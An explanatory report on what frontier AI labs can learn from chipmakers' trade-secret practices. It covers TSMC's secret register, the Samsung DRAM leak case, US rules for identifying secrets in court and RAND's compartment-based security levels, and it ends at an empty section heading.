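# What frontier AI labs can borrow from chipmakers' trade-secret protection

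## What chipmakers and AI labs are protecting

A trade secret is information that has value because few people know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A customer list can qualify, and so can the instructions for making an advanced computer chip. Chipmakers rely heavily on trade secrets. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory chips, spend years working out how to produce each process node (a generation of chip-manufacturing technology, such as 3nm or 2nm), and much of what they learn is never published. To protect that knowledge, companies in the industry register their secrets, require suppliers to keep information confidential, keep the newest processes in their home countries, and place restrictions on engineers who leave.

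Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also own assets that consist entirely of information and that a rival or a foreign government would want. Whether the chip industry's habits would help them depends on how closely a lab's secrets resemble a chipmaker's. No published study appears to make that comparison in full. Lawyers have written about chip processes, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, compares two kinds of AI secret with each other. Comparing a chipmaker's secrets with a lab's therefore requires inference from these separate sources.

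### The three legal requirements

Trade secret law is much the same in most countries because Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement sets a minimum standard for every member of the World Trade Organization. A guide for businesses from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists the article's three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The European Union's directive has the same conditions, as WIPO's *Protecting trade secrets* shows, and so does Taiwan's law, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Leak Case* (2025).

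A company can share a trade secret with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement without giving up its secret status, and two companies that worked out the same thing separately can both hold it as a trade secret. A secret combination of well-known parts can also qualify; WIPO gives the example of a process for mixing known chemicals. This matters a lot for chips and AI, where much of the value probably lies in how known steps are combined.

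Information can meet the value requirement for a trade secret without producing income. Knowledge of failed experiments has value because a competitor can use it to avoid repeating them, so a lab's record of failed training runs could be a trade secret. The cost of the research doesn't affect whether the information meets this requirement.

What counts as "reasonable steps" depends on the size of the company, how valuable the information is, how long it will stay valuable and what the precautions would cost. The usual steps are passwords, firewalls, confidentiality agreements, staff training and limiting access to people who need it. A start-up can do less than a large company, but the more a secret matters to its holder, the more the holder generally has to do to protect it.

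No office registers trade secrets, so protection begins at once and lasts as long as the three conditions hold. Even information that exists only in someone's memory can qualify. But without registration, a company that goes to court must prove all three conditions itself. The right is also narrow, because the law only forbids people to obtain, use or disclose a secret dishonestly. A rival may discover the secret independently, and if the rival publishes it, no one can protect it any longer. In general, a customer may also take a product apart to see how it works, although in some countries a contract can forbid this. Employees who leave may take their general skills and experience with them.

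### Why chipmakers keep recipes out of patents

A process recipe is the sequence of operations that a fab, or chip factory, performs on each silicon wafer, together with the machine settings for each step. Samsung's recipe for one generation of DRAM, the working memory in computers, had roughly 600 steps, according to VnExpress in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. It specified the equipment and its settings. Tom's Hardware reported in *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* that the details included gas flow ratios and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries a circuit pattern onto the wafer.

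The alternative to secrecy is a patent, which lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years, even if they arrive at it independently. In return, the owner lets the patent office publish the invention, usually 18 months after the application. In many countries this happens before the office decides whether to grant the patent, so a rejected applicant can lose the secret without getting a patent.

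Patenting a chip process is a poor exchange because the owner would struggle to catch anyone infringing. The law firm EIP says in *Trade Secrets* (2025) that the choice between a patent and secrecy depends largely on whether an inventor can detect the invention in the finished product. The structure of a device on a chip is often visible to someone who takes the chip apart, which makes a patent worth having. The manufacturing steps typically leave no such trace. Finnegan (2019), another law firm, gives the example of a patent claim on "isotropically etching the second layer", which means removing a layer of material evenly in all directions. If an analyst opens a rival's chip and finds no second layer, the rival may have etched it away, which would infringe the patent, or the layer may never have existed. The chip alone may not show which happened, and competitors can meanwhile learn how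 to do the etching from the patent.

Chipmakers file many patents. TSMC applied for 562 invention patents in Taiwan in the second quarter of 2025 and had led the country's domestic applicants for nine years running. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, reported that the company still relies mainly on trade secrets. A company can use both, patenting a device that anyone could inspect while keeping secret how it makes the device.

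A chipmaker that chooses secrecy over a patent gives up protection against independent discovery. WIPO advises companies to prefer a patent when competitors are likely to reach the same invention on their own. But it adds that when products have short lives and being first matters most, a patent that takes a few years to get may not be worth the wait.

AI labs have even less choice. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) argues that trade secrecy is often their only legal protection. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, and a model's weights come out of a mathematical process. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, and the description of a new algorithm may well count as one. They also require an invention specific enough to define, whereas Musser attributes most progress in AI to a mixture of better data, more computing power, management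 and know-how.

The argument about detection also applies to AI. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a blog post by a legal scholar who has published on the subject, relays the claim that if an algorithm is obscure enough to be a trade secret, an infringer's use of it would be very hard to spot. The post says only that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets. As evidence, it notes that AI companies withhold the weights of most of their models and treat releasing weights as a large part of what makes a model open. This is better evidence of what the companies believe than of what a court would decide.

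### Weights and training methods

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They make up a file, and whoever holds the file and enough computers can run the model. A file has a location, which gives the lab something definite to guard. It can keep the weights on a small number of servers and off employees' laptops, a rule that RAND had already set out in its 2024 report on protecting weights. (A rival can also imitate a model by training another on its outputs, which is called distillation, but that copies the behaviour and leaves the file where it was.)

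Training methods are the techniques, settings and know-how a lab uses to build and improve its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, defined as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or other desirable features. Some apply before or during the main training run, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data. Others apply after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. The definition also covers methods for running a finished model faster or getting better answers from it, so it is somewhat broader than "training" suggests. It excludes the weights themselves, raw data, computing power and anything already public, unless a company has built the public idea into a proprietary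 implementation.

Unlike weights, the same training method may be in several places at once, such as in code on a developer's machine, on a page of internal documentation and in the memories of three researchers. Each copy can be stolen in a different way. For example, a hacker can take the code, and someone talking with a researcher over dinner can draw out the idea.

The RAND researchers describe methods by six characteristics, four of which affect how hard a method is to protect:

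- Size: a trick that fits in a few sentences is easier to steal than an engineering system.
- Access: the more staff who need a method for their work, the more people who can leak it.
- Medium: a method may live in documents, code, slides or memory, and a thief has to go about each differently.
- Observability: outsiders can infer some methods from a model's behaviour. Competitors could see the idea of a reasoning model as soon as one was on sale, while a subtle training trick may leave no sign at all, much like the etching step.

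A method's value to a thief depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how readily the method works on other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or someone else finds it.

The report finds that secrets with more strategic value do not seem to be easier to defend, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect just a few of the most important ones. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was among the most consequential ideas in the field. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The workshop had 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time, so the finding is informed judgment rather than a measurement.

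It also conflicts slightly with Musser's account. If progress comes mostly from many small improvements working together, one overheard idea should not be worth much. Both descriptions are probably right, but about different methods. In the RAND report, insights range from a tuning trick to a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, and a lab has to protect all of them.

### The three assets compared

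| | Process recipe | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily can someone copy it? | The written steps, easily; the know-how behind them, much less so | Exactly, like any file, but the file is very large | Anything from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Can a person carry it in their head? | Parts of it; the full list of steps takes a notebook | No | Often, if it is a single idea; not a whole pipeline |
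| How long does it stay valuable? | Many years | Until newer models overtake it | From weeks to years |
| What else must a thief own to use it? | A fab, its tools and engineers | Enough computers to run the model | Computers, data and skilled staff |

The best evidence on recipes comes from a criminal case. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's DRAM process to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker. They allege that a Samsung researcher copied out the steps by hand, believing the company would notice copied files or photographs. The 600 steps, which Samsung had taken five years to develop, filled 12 pages, according to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*.

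So the written part of a recipe is compact and easy to copy. The rest is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have not written down, such as what an engineer does when a step drifts out of tolerance. Prosecutors in the case say CXMT also hired important Samsung staff, which hints that tacit knowledge matters, though CXMT may have wanted them chiefly as a way to get at the documents.

Unlike chipmaking know-how, a model's weights can be copied perfectly, and a thief doesn't need to understand them. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which is far too much to write in a notebook or memorise. Training methods range from single ideas, which an employee can carry out of the building without meaning to, to complete pipelines, which have to be taken as files.

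TSMC's accounts show that old chipmaking processes keep earning money for years. The company began mass production at 7nm in 2018, and in the third quarter of 2026 that node still brought in 10% of its wafer revenue and older nodes another 21%, according to *台積電財報* (黃, 2026), a report in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. The shares had been 11% and 23% a quarter earlier (TSMC, 2026), but total revenue grew by almost 18% in between, so revenue from 7nm and older nodes held steady or grew slightly. This does not quite show that the recipes for these processes are still worth stealing, since loyal customers and fully paid-for machines would produce the same figures.

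Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for weights, but it can be estimated. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. If that pace has held, a rival can match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing power it originally took, so stealing the old weights saves only that much. The model's abilities do not fade, however, so its age matters less to a thief who wants it for an attack rather than to compete. The advantage from a method varies more, lasting anywhere from weeks to years.

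The assets differ most in the last row of the table. A recipe is useless to anyone without a fab, the right tools and people who can run them. CXMT had these or could buy them. IBTimes UK reported in *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China* that prosecutors put the local government's investment in the company at 2.6 trillion won. According to TechSpot, prosecutors say the leak let CXMT skip much of the trial and error that a new generation of memory normally requires.

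A thief can use stolen weights immediately, with no research programme and far fewer computers than it took to train the model. A stolen method takes more work to use because it doesn't come with a model to run. The RAND researchers imagine a thief who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. That thief could have improved every language model they trained from then on, provided they had the computers, data and engineers to train one. A thief without those could still have sold the method to someone who had them.

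It follows that a process recipe is much closer to a training method than to a set of weights, though neither RAND nor the lawyers draw this conclusion. People can carry away a good part of either a recipe or a training method, but only an organisation that already has costly equipment and skilled staff can use it. Because few companies in the world could run a leaked recipe, a chipmaker keeps some protection that a lab would not have if its weights leaked. The likeness between recipes and training methods is limited, however, because a recipe gives settings for particular machines, while many training methods work on whatever hardware the thief has.

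Whether a chipmaking practice would help a lab therefore depends on which asset it would protect (the weights, the training methods, both or neither) and whether it relies on something that only chipmaking has. For example, a measure that works because a thief would still have to build a fab would not protect model weights, which can run on rented computers.

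## Making a register of secrets

A company has to write down what a secret is before it can limit access to it, remind a departing engineer about it or sue over it. An internal register is therefore a sensible first step for a lab. TSMC has kept one, its Trade Secret Registration System, since 2013 and has written about it often, though mostly to promote it.

### How TSMC's register works

TSMC employees enter their own inventions in the register, and the legal department runs the system, as the company explained when it added features in 2019. The company accepts a wide range of material. Its sustainability report for 2025 defines trade secrets as technical or commercial innovations that contribute to its competitive advantage and must stay confidential.

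The employee fills in a standard form, and TSMC calls the results "formatted records". In 2022 the company offered suppliers a template of the form, but its public accounts of the system do not list the fields. It also does not say who, if anyone, checks an ordinary entry. Employees made 154,595 entries in 2025, about 600 per working day, so close legal review of each one seems unlikely.

Every year a committee of experts picks out the entries that have done most for TSMC's competitiveness and gives the employees who wrote them a Golden Trade Secret Award. In 2025 TSMC gave 568 of these awards to 2,315 employees, or about one award for every 270 entries made that year. Managers have also presented the awards at production meetings in the fabs to encourage other staff to register trade secrets, according to TSMC's *A Record High of Over 8,800 Trade Secrets Registered*.

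TSMC has added software to the register. In 2019 it introduced an automatic reminder for technology developers and a chatbot for common questions. In 2023 it added a model that scores both the entries and the people who wrote them. TSMC uses the scores to find promising employees who have never won an award, and colleagues who have won several then coach them. According to TSMC (2026), 120 employees had received coaching by 2025, and 22 of them went on to win an award. In 2026 the company launched a language model trained on award-winning entries. The model ranks new entries, suggests improvements to their authors and produces a list of award candidates for the committee.

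Some of the tools are more about protection. In 2024 TSMC grouped eleven systems into one management centre, including a "monitoring and matching" system, and listed preventing misappropriation as one of the centre's services. It did not explain what the matching system compares. TrendForce, citing the Liberty Times, reported that the register also covers customers and suppliers, to keep their technology from being mixed up with TSMC's. *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says* (Lee, Reuters interview, August 2025) reported that the database connects to the company's personnel and IT systems and tracks joint development with outside partners. The matching system may therefore check for overlap with partners' technology, but that is a guess.

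Most of these tools are meant to draw good ideas out of employees. Fortune Hsieh, the TSMC lawyer whom Lee interviewed, said the register came from the idea that companies should catalogue their secrets in a way that encourages innovation. Hsieh said the ultimate goal was to keep more technology inside the company.

### How fast the register has grown

In 2018 employees registered just over 8,800 secrets, then a record. The total passed 100,000 by January 2021, with 30,000 employees contributing, then 200,000 by July 2022 and 340,000 by September 2023. Hsieh told Lee that it was more than 610,000 at the end of July 2025. TSMC published the newest figure, 670,000, in May 2026.

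TSMC's two reports for 2025 give different totals for the secrets registered between 2013 and 2025. The total is 656,387 in the annual report and 629,215 in the sustainability report. TSMC does not explain the difference, which is only about 4% and matters little. The smaller total fits the yearly figures in the sustainability report, which rise from 60,388 entries in 2021 to 154,595 in 2025. It also fits the 475,462 that TSMC reported for the end of 2024. The larger total is easier to reconcile with Hsieh's figure of 610,000 in July.

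The pace picked up after 2018. If no earlier year beat that record, employees had made at most about 53,000 entries by the end of 2018. The sustainability report's figures imply about 95,500 by the end of 2020, so employees must have made more than 40,000 in 2019 and 2020. TSMC introduced its automatic reminders in 2019, which may explain part of the increase.

### What a register proves, and whether it prevents leaks

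A dated entry is evidence that the company had a particular piece of knowledge on that date and regarded it as its own secret. A company that sues needs such evidence. Jeanne Wang, a partner at the Taipei law firm Tsar & Tsai, told Lee that a register makes the relevant information much faster to retrieve, and that without one a company has to spend a lot of effort finding it. She called such systems rare among global companies.

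The date can also help a company defend itself. If a supplier accuses a chipmaker of taking its idea, an entry dated before the two began working together shows that the chipmaker already had it.

A register also helps employees, because they can look up what they must not talk about. This is especially useful in AI research, where it is often hard to tell a researcher's general skill from the lab's secrets. At an exit interview, a manager can go through the entries that the departing researcher wrote or opened.

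An entry in the register is only the company's own claim. It does not show that competitors lacked the knowledge or that the company protected it. Because the company controls the database, a defendant may ask whether someone edited the entry later. Registering a recipe also does not make it harder for an engineer to copy.

There is no good evidence that TSMC's register has reduced leaks. The company does not publish a leak rate, and thefts have continued since 2013. *TSMC Prosecutes Ex-Employee for Leaking Secrets* (Patterson, 2017) reported the company's second such prosecution in five years. In 2025 prosecutors charged people over the copying of its 2nm process. *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* (Liu) reported that prosecutors also indicted a former deputy manager over secrets about what Taiwan classes as core national technologies. These cases don't show that the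 register failed, since nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without it.

Every available account of how TSMC caught someone involves monitoring. In the 2017 case, the employee had printed an "abnormal volume" of documents about the 28nm process. The legal scholar 章 (2026) notes in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* that TSMC has not disclosed how it discovered the 2nm leak. Press reports credit graded access rights, detailed logs and automatic alerts about unusual behaviour.

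In a 2026 case over an older process for power chips, TSMC also had to tell judges how it keeps its information secret. It cited controls on remote connections and offices, and the confidentiality contracts that employees sign (Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, order *115年度刑營秘聲字第7號*).

Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration certified TSMC's intellectual property management at the top grade in 2021 and renewed the certificate in 2024. The grade assesses management and doesn't measure leaks. A register will probably help a lab organise access and prepare for court, but the lab will need other measures to prevent leaks.

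### Naming the secret in a US court

AI companies have begun to sue over trade secrets, and a company that sues has to say what the secret is. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, Section 2019.210 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires anyone who sues under the state's trade secret law to identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before they can begin discovery about it. Discovery is the stage at which each side has to give the other documents and answer its questions.

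The rule goes back to a dispute in the chip industry. In *Diodes v. Franzen* (1968), a maker of semiconductor diodes sued former executives who had set up a rival, alleging they had taken a secret process. A California appeal court found the company's description of the process too vague. The description had to be detailed enough to separate the secret from what people in the trade already knew, and to let the defendants work out roughly where its boundaries lay. Otherwise a company could sue, read through its rival's files and then claim whatever it found there as its own secret.

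In *Advanced Modular Sputtering v. Superior Court* (2005), a case about machines that deposit thin films on wafers, another California appeal court said that a plaintiff need not define every minute detail of its claimed secret at the outset.

Federal law is looser about timing. In *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not require a company to identify its secrets before discovery. The company must still identify them later in the case, and the same court ruled in *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020) that catch-all phrases are not enough.

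A description like "our pretraining method" would very likely fail, so a lab needs one closer to what TSMC gives the Taiwanese courts. A 2025 order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院), *114年度刑營秘聲字第6號*, lists the materials and thickness of a protective layer, the materials and settings of a cleaning solution, and each fab's main quality measures. Describing a secret to a court need not make it public. Both Taiwanese orders bar the people who receive TSMC's documents from using them outside the case, and American judges can issue similar orders.

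A company that claims the theft of tens of thousands of secrets may wear itself out proving that each one exists, as 章 points out. So a register is more useful if it lets the lawyers pick out a few precise, well-documented entries.

### A procedure for a lab

The one clear rule a lab can take from TSMC's practice is that the people who make a discovery should write its register entry. The other rules are proposals that follow from the legal tests and from how training methods differ from process recipes.

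A finding should be entered if it has changed how the lab trains or runs its models and would save a competitor substantial work. Failed experiments qualify if they ruled out an expensive approach. Published ideas should be left out unless the lab has built its own version, in which case the entry should cover only what the lab added.

Deciding how finely to divide a method is harder. A reasonable rule is to start a new entry wherever the owner, the list of people who need access or the likely lifetime changes. A lab's system for preparing training data might then need separate entries for the filter that scores web pages, the technique for removing duplicates and the schedule for mixing sources. It might also need an entry for how these fit together, since the combination can itself be a secret. If the whole system had a single entry, everyone who works on removing duplicates would also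 have access to the mixing schedule. A separate entry for every setting would make the register too hard to search.

An entry's author should propose its sensitivity grade, and someone outside the team should make the decision, because an author may grade too high in the hope of an award or too low in the hope of publishing. RAND's list of characteristics, described in the previous section, suggests what to look for. A method deserves the highest grade if it is short, works on other companies' models and leaves no visible trace in the finished product, so some of the simplest-looking ideas will need the most protection.

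Every entry also needs a review date. 章 observes that information can become a secret and later stop being one. Since training methods stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, three months seems a sensible default. At the review, the owner renews the entry, lowers its grade or closes it. If another lab publishes the method, the owner should close the entry at once. The lab should keep closed entries, because a dispute may reach court several years after the work was done. Closing an entry shouldn't by itself give anyone permission to publish, since an outdated method can still show where the lab's research was heading.

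A register entry can give away a short method, which is a bigger problem for AI labs than for chipmakers. An entry for a 600-step recipe can describe it in general terms and point to the document, but if a training trick takes three sentences to explain, an entry precise enough for a court contains the whole trick. A lab should therefore split each entry in two. A bland title, the owner and the grade go in a catalogue that all research staff can search, and the description goes in an encrypted part that only people on the access list can open.

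The lab may later have to show that nobody has altered the description, which it can do with a cryptographic hash. This is a short string computed from the text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. An outside timestamping service can record the hash without seeing the text. If the description is short, the lab should add a long random string to the text before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone who saw the hash could guess likely recipes and test each guess against it.

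### An entry for a data-mixing recipe

A data-mixing recipe sets how much of a model's training text comes from each source, such as web pages or code, and how those shares change during training. This entry and all its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and catalogue title | M-0417, "Late-stage data schedule" |
| Type | Training method; part of M-0400, the data preparation system |
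| Description (encrypted) | During the last 15% of training, lower general web text from 62% to 35% of the mix. Raise code from 18% to 30% and mathematics from 8% to 23%. Leave everything else at 12%. Make the change gradually over the first fifth of this stage. |
| What is already public | Labs change the mix late in training, and extra code and mathematics can improve reasoning |
| What is secret | These shares, the starting point and the gradual change, in combination |
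| Evidence of value (encrypted) | In six runs of a small model, the schedule matched the old score on the lab's mathematics test with 9% less computing power. In three more runs, starting halfway through training made general knowledge worse. |
| Creators | Two researchers on the data team, by name and employee number |
| Dates | First experiment 27 August 2026; entry 14 September 2026 |
| Origin | The team developed it in-house, with no supplier's data and nothing from a former employer |
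| Known copies | Training configuration file; experiment report of 2 September; one slide, which its author deleted on 15 September |
| Who may open it | Eleven named people: seven on the data team, three who launch training runs and the security reviewer |
| Grade | High, the top of three, because it is short, works on other models and is hard to see from outside |
| Who set the grade | The head of another research team, with the security reviewer, on 18 September 2026 |
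| Protection | Restricted code repository; no copies on laptops; the system logs each opening |
| Hash | Begins 9f3c; an outside service recorded it on 14 September 2026 |
| Review date | 14 December 2026, or earlier if anyone publishes the method |
| Status | Active |

A court would look most closely at the two lines in the entry that separate what is public from what is secret. Without them, a defendant could point to a published paper about changing the mix late in training and argue that there was no secret to steal. The line about origin matters most when a researcher has recently arrived from another lab, because that lab may later ask where the idea came from.

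### Weights need an inventory of copies

An entry like this would be almost useless for model weights. Nobody can describe in a paragraph what is secret about a trillion numbers, and nobody needs to, because the file is enough to identify the secret. A lab is also unlikely to have trouble proving that it trained its own model, but it may not know how many copies exist or where they are.

Ordinary work produces many copies of a model's weights. A training run saves intermediate versions in case it crashes. Engineers make compressed versions, which cost less to run, and send them to several data centres. Other teams take copies to test or train further. An inventory should have a line for each copy, recording the model and version, the location, the people and programs that can read the file, and the deadline for deleting it. For example, one line might list a compressed version of the lab's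 newest model, stored on a customer-facing cluster in Oregon, readable by the serving software and two administrators, and due for deletion by 31 March 2027.

Software can keep most of the inventory up to date by scanning storage and comparing the files it finds with those recorded. A file missing from the inventory is a warning sign, whether it comes from a thief or a careless colleague. Comparing hashes will not catch everything, because compressing a model changes its hash, so the inventory also has to record which copy each version came from. After a theft, the inventory would narrow down the places the file could have come from. A register of ideas can't do the same for a training method, because some copies are in people's heads.

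### How registers go wrong

A register gathers a company's best secrets in one place, which makes it a target. When Lee asked about this, Hsieh said that cybersecurity had been a basic consideration from the start and that automatic encryption would stop hackers from reading any files they obtained. Encryption protects against a thief who copies the stored files, but not against an insider or a hacker who has taken over an employee's account, because the system decrypts entries for anyone with the right access. TSMC's new language model may add another way to get at the secrets, since someone who can question a model trained on the best entries may be able to draw out their contents. A lab should block bulk downloads, watch for people who open many entries outside their own field, and think hard before training a model on the encrypted descriptions.

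Targets and rewards can fill a register with trivia. TSMC had a target for the number of registrations in 2018, and that year its chief executive gave one special award for effective ways of increasing the number. Between 2018 and 2025, yearly entries grew more than seventeenfold, while spending on research and development nearly tripled. Some of that growth may be know-how that employees had never recorded before. The awards can't be the whole cause, because they have become rarer relative to entries. TSMC had given about one for every 60 entries by the end of 2020 and one for every 170 by the end of 2025. Still, it is hard to believe that the company now makes seventeen times as many discoveries worth protecting as it did in 2018. In a lab, near-duplicate entries and a rush of entries just before the awards would be signs that the register is filling with trivia. It would be safer to reward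 entries that are still in use a year later.

Labels can lose their meaning in the same way. A Taiwanese university's website hosts recruitment slides from TSMC marked "Security C - TSMC Secret" on page after page. The slides tell students where the company's packaging plants are and which degrees suit the jobs. The label probably came with the slide template, but employees who see it on recruitment slides have less reason to take it seriously on a process document.

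Entries also go out of date, which is a bigger danger for a lab than for a chipmaker, whose processes stay useful for longer. TSMC's published totals count everything employees have registered since 2013, so they don't show how many entries still matter. If a lab neglected its register for six months, the register could describe in detail how the lab trained its previous model but not its current one. The lab can easily tell whether its register is out of date by counting the entries past their review date and checking whether the settings of its latest training run match any entry.

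Vague entries are hard to notice because they look fine to the people who wrote them. To test an entry, the lab can give it and a newly published paper to a researcher on another team who has permission to read the entry, and ask whether the paper reveals the secret. If the researcher can't tell, a judge probably won't be able to either. The lab should also assume that a defendant's lawyers will ask to see the register. If they find the description of a top-graded secret in a folder open to the whole company, it will help them argue that the lab never took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

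## Limiting what each employee knows and what the lab publishes

Each entry in a lab's register lists the people who may open it, and someone has to decide how long that list should be. Chipmakers can keep these lists fairly short because a process recipe divides into separate operations. AI research is harder to divide, and when OpenAI tried, some of its staff complained. A lab also has to decide what to publish, since a paper reveals a method to everyone.

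### How a fab divides a recipe

A wafer goes through hundreds of operations, and each one usually happens inside a single machine. One machine lays down a film, another prints a pattern on it with light, and another etches away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. Fabs usually divide their engineers the same way, into groups for printing, etching, films and cleaning. An etching engineer has to know what material arrives, how thick it is and what shape should come out, and can check the shape by measuring the wafer. The engineer has little need for the settings that another group used to make the film. A technician needs to know even less, because the machine stores the settings.

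Chipmakers publish very little about which employees may see which parts of a recipe. TSMC's annual report for 2025 treats lithography (the printing step) and masks (the stencils for it) as separate areas of research. It also distinguishes central research on new technologies from individual fabs' work on improving their processes. Access to secrets probably follows similar divisions, but this is an inference from how the work is organised.

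Fabs also share a lot. WaferTech, a TSMC fab in the United States, told the Vancouver Business Journal in the early 2010s that it used a system of "best-known methods" to pass improvements between fabs. It also had thousands of precise operating instructions and strict rules on proprietary information. Sharing and secrecy are compatible because etching engineers at different fabs can compare notes without either learning the rest of the recipe.

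Some people have to see the whole recipe. Integration engineers can't make the separate steps work together if they know only one step's settings. The Samsung researcher who allegedly copied out about 600 steps by hand must have had access to nearly all of them. So dividing a recipe reduces the number of people who could leak it, but some still could.

Limiting what each employee knows also makes each leak less useful. TechSpot points out that competitors can buy the same machines as TSMC, but no manual explains how to run a process at the limit of what is possible. A thief who had only the etching settings would still have to work out hundreds of other steps and how they affect one another.

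### Why AI research is harder to divide

A lab can't inspect a half-trained model the way an engineer measures a wafer. The data, architecture and training settings all affect the final result, and a change that helps with one mixture of data may do nothing with another. Researchers therefore want to know what other teams are doing.

Scaling laws are a good example. These formulas relate a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include them among the methods a lab might want to protect. One well-known result, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, was that labs with a fixed amount of computing power should often train smaller models on more data. A researcher who could see only the model sizes, or only the data, could not have discovered this.

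The difference from chipmaking is one of degree. Steps in a fab also affect one another, so chipmakers employ integration engineers who work across them, and some of a lab's work separates cleanly. For example, an engineer who makes a finished model run faster for customers rarely needs to know how another team filtered the model's training data. But a lab probably needs more people who know how the steps fit together, and some of them will be its most inventive researchers.

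### RAND's study and its five levels

The most detailed plan for dividing AI research comes from the RAND study of training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 20 experts in San Francisco in May 2025. Beforehand, the experts rated on worksheets how feasible various attacks were and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or stricter than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and collected comments on a draft.

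The resulting list had 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain a method. RAND had already identified 38 of them in its 2024 report on weights. Most of the six new ones are possible because people can speak, read or remember a method. They include drawing a researcher out in conversation, getting information from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered human spying and careless talk the most urgent threats, and thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords or a talkative former employee.

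Technical controls do little to stop an employee from revealing secrets in conversation at a party, but a lab can limit how much each employee knows. The researchers therefore make compartments the central principle of their plan. A compartment is a defined body of information open only to people on its access list. The plan has five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rules on compartments |
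|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security experience, a few days and $1,000 | None; any employee can open any secret |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it, and managers decide who does |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Each compartment has a codeword, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement; software enforces the list and logs transfers |
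| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Each compartment has its own encryption keys; two people must approve access to the most sensitive material |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, $1 billion and a state's infrastructure | The top compartments have separate buildings and suppliers, and nobody works in two of them at once |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that labs could start on the first three levels now, and that staff would begin to notice the restrictions at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates. At level 5, researchers could not work from home, would need permission for some travel and might have to live on site. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it only plausible that the lab would stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

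Eight of the 20 experts specialised in security engineering or security leadership, and only one in AI research. The panel was therefore better qualified to judge how attackers might get in than how much the restrictions would slow a research team.

### What one researcher would receive

The RAND study uses an invented company, FrontierOrg, to make the levels easier to compare. FrontierOrg has a training recipe that reaches a given capability with much less computing power than its competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the data team, is deciding which data to prioritise next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mixture, but not the recipe itself.

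At a lab with no security rules, an employee messages a colleague on the training team, who pastes the full training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. She then downloads it to her laptop. At security level 1, she reads the full recipe in the training team's repository. The lab encrypts and logs its communications at this level, but an attacker who steals any employee's password can read everything she read.

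At level 2, Dr. Chen can't open the repository. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The arrangement depends on managers' judgment, and no software enforces it.

By level 3, the training team's work is in a compartment called ALPINE and the data team's is in one called SUMMIT. A researcher with access to ALPINE writes a summary that omits the techniques and settings, then sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

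Level 4 adds a second person's approval and a hidden marker in Dr. Chen's copy that would help investigators trace a leak. If she uses the summary in her own document, the operating system restricts where she can send that document too. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who cannot see the technical content forward her request, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive.

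From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen receives much the same information. The higher levels mainly make it harder for her, or for someone who has broken into her account, to get anything more. This suggests that a lab would get a lot of the benefit from the easiest step, which is to stop sending whole recipes to people who need one fact about them, although the RAND researchers don't draw this conclusion.

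The case is also easy because Dr. Chen knows what to ask and a short summary answers her question. Suppose instead that her team's way of removing duplicate text clashed with a setting in the recipe. If neither team suspected this, neither would ask about it, and the lab might waste a lot of computing power before anyone found the cause. Short methods are also hard to summarize safely, because a useful summary may reveal the whole method, just as a register entry can.

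### The cost in productivity

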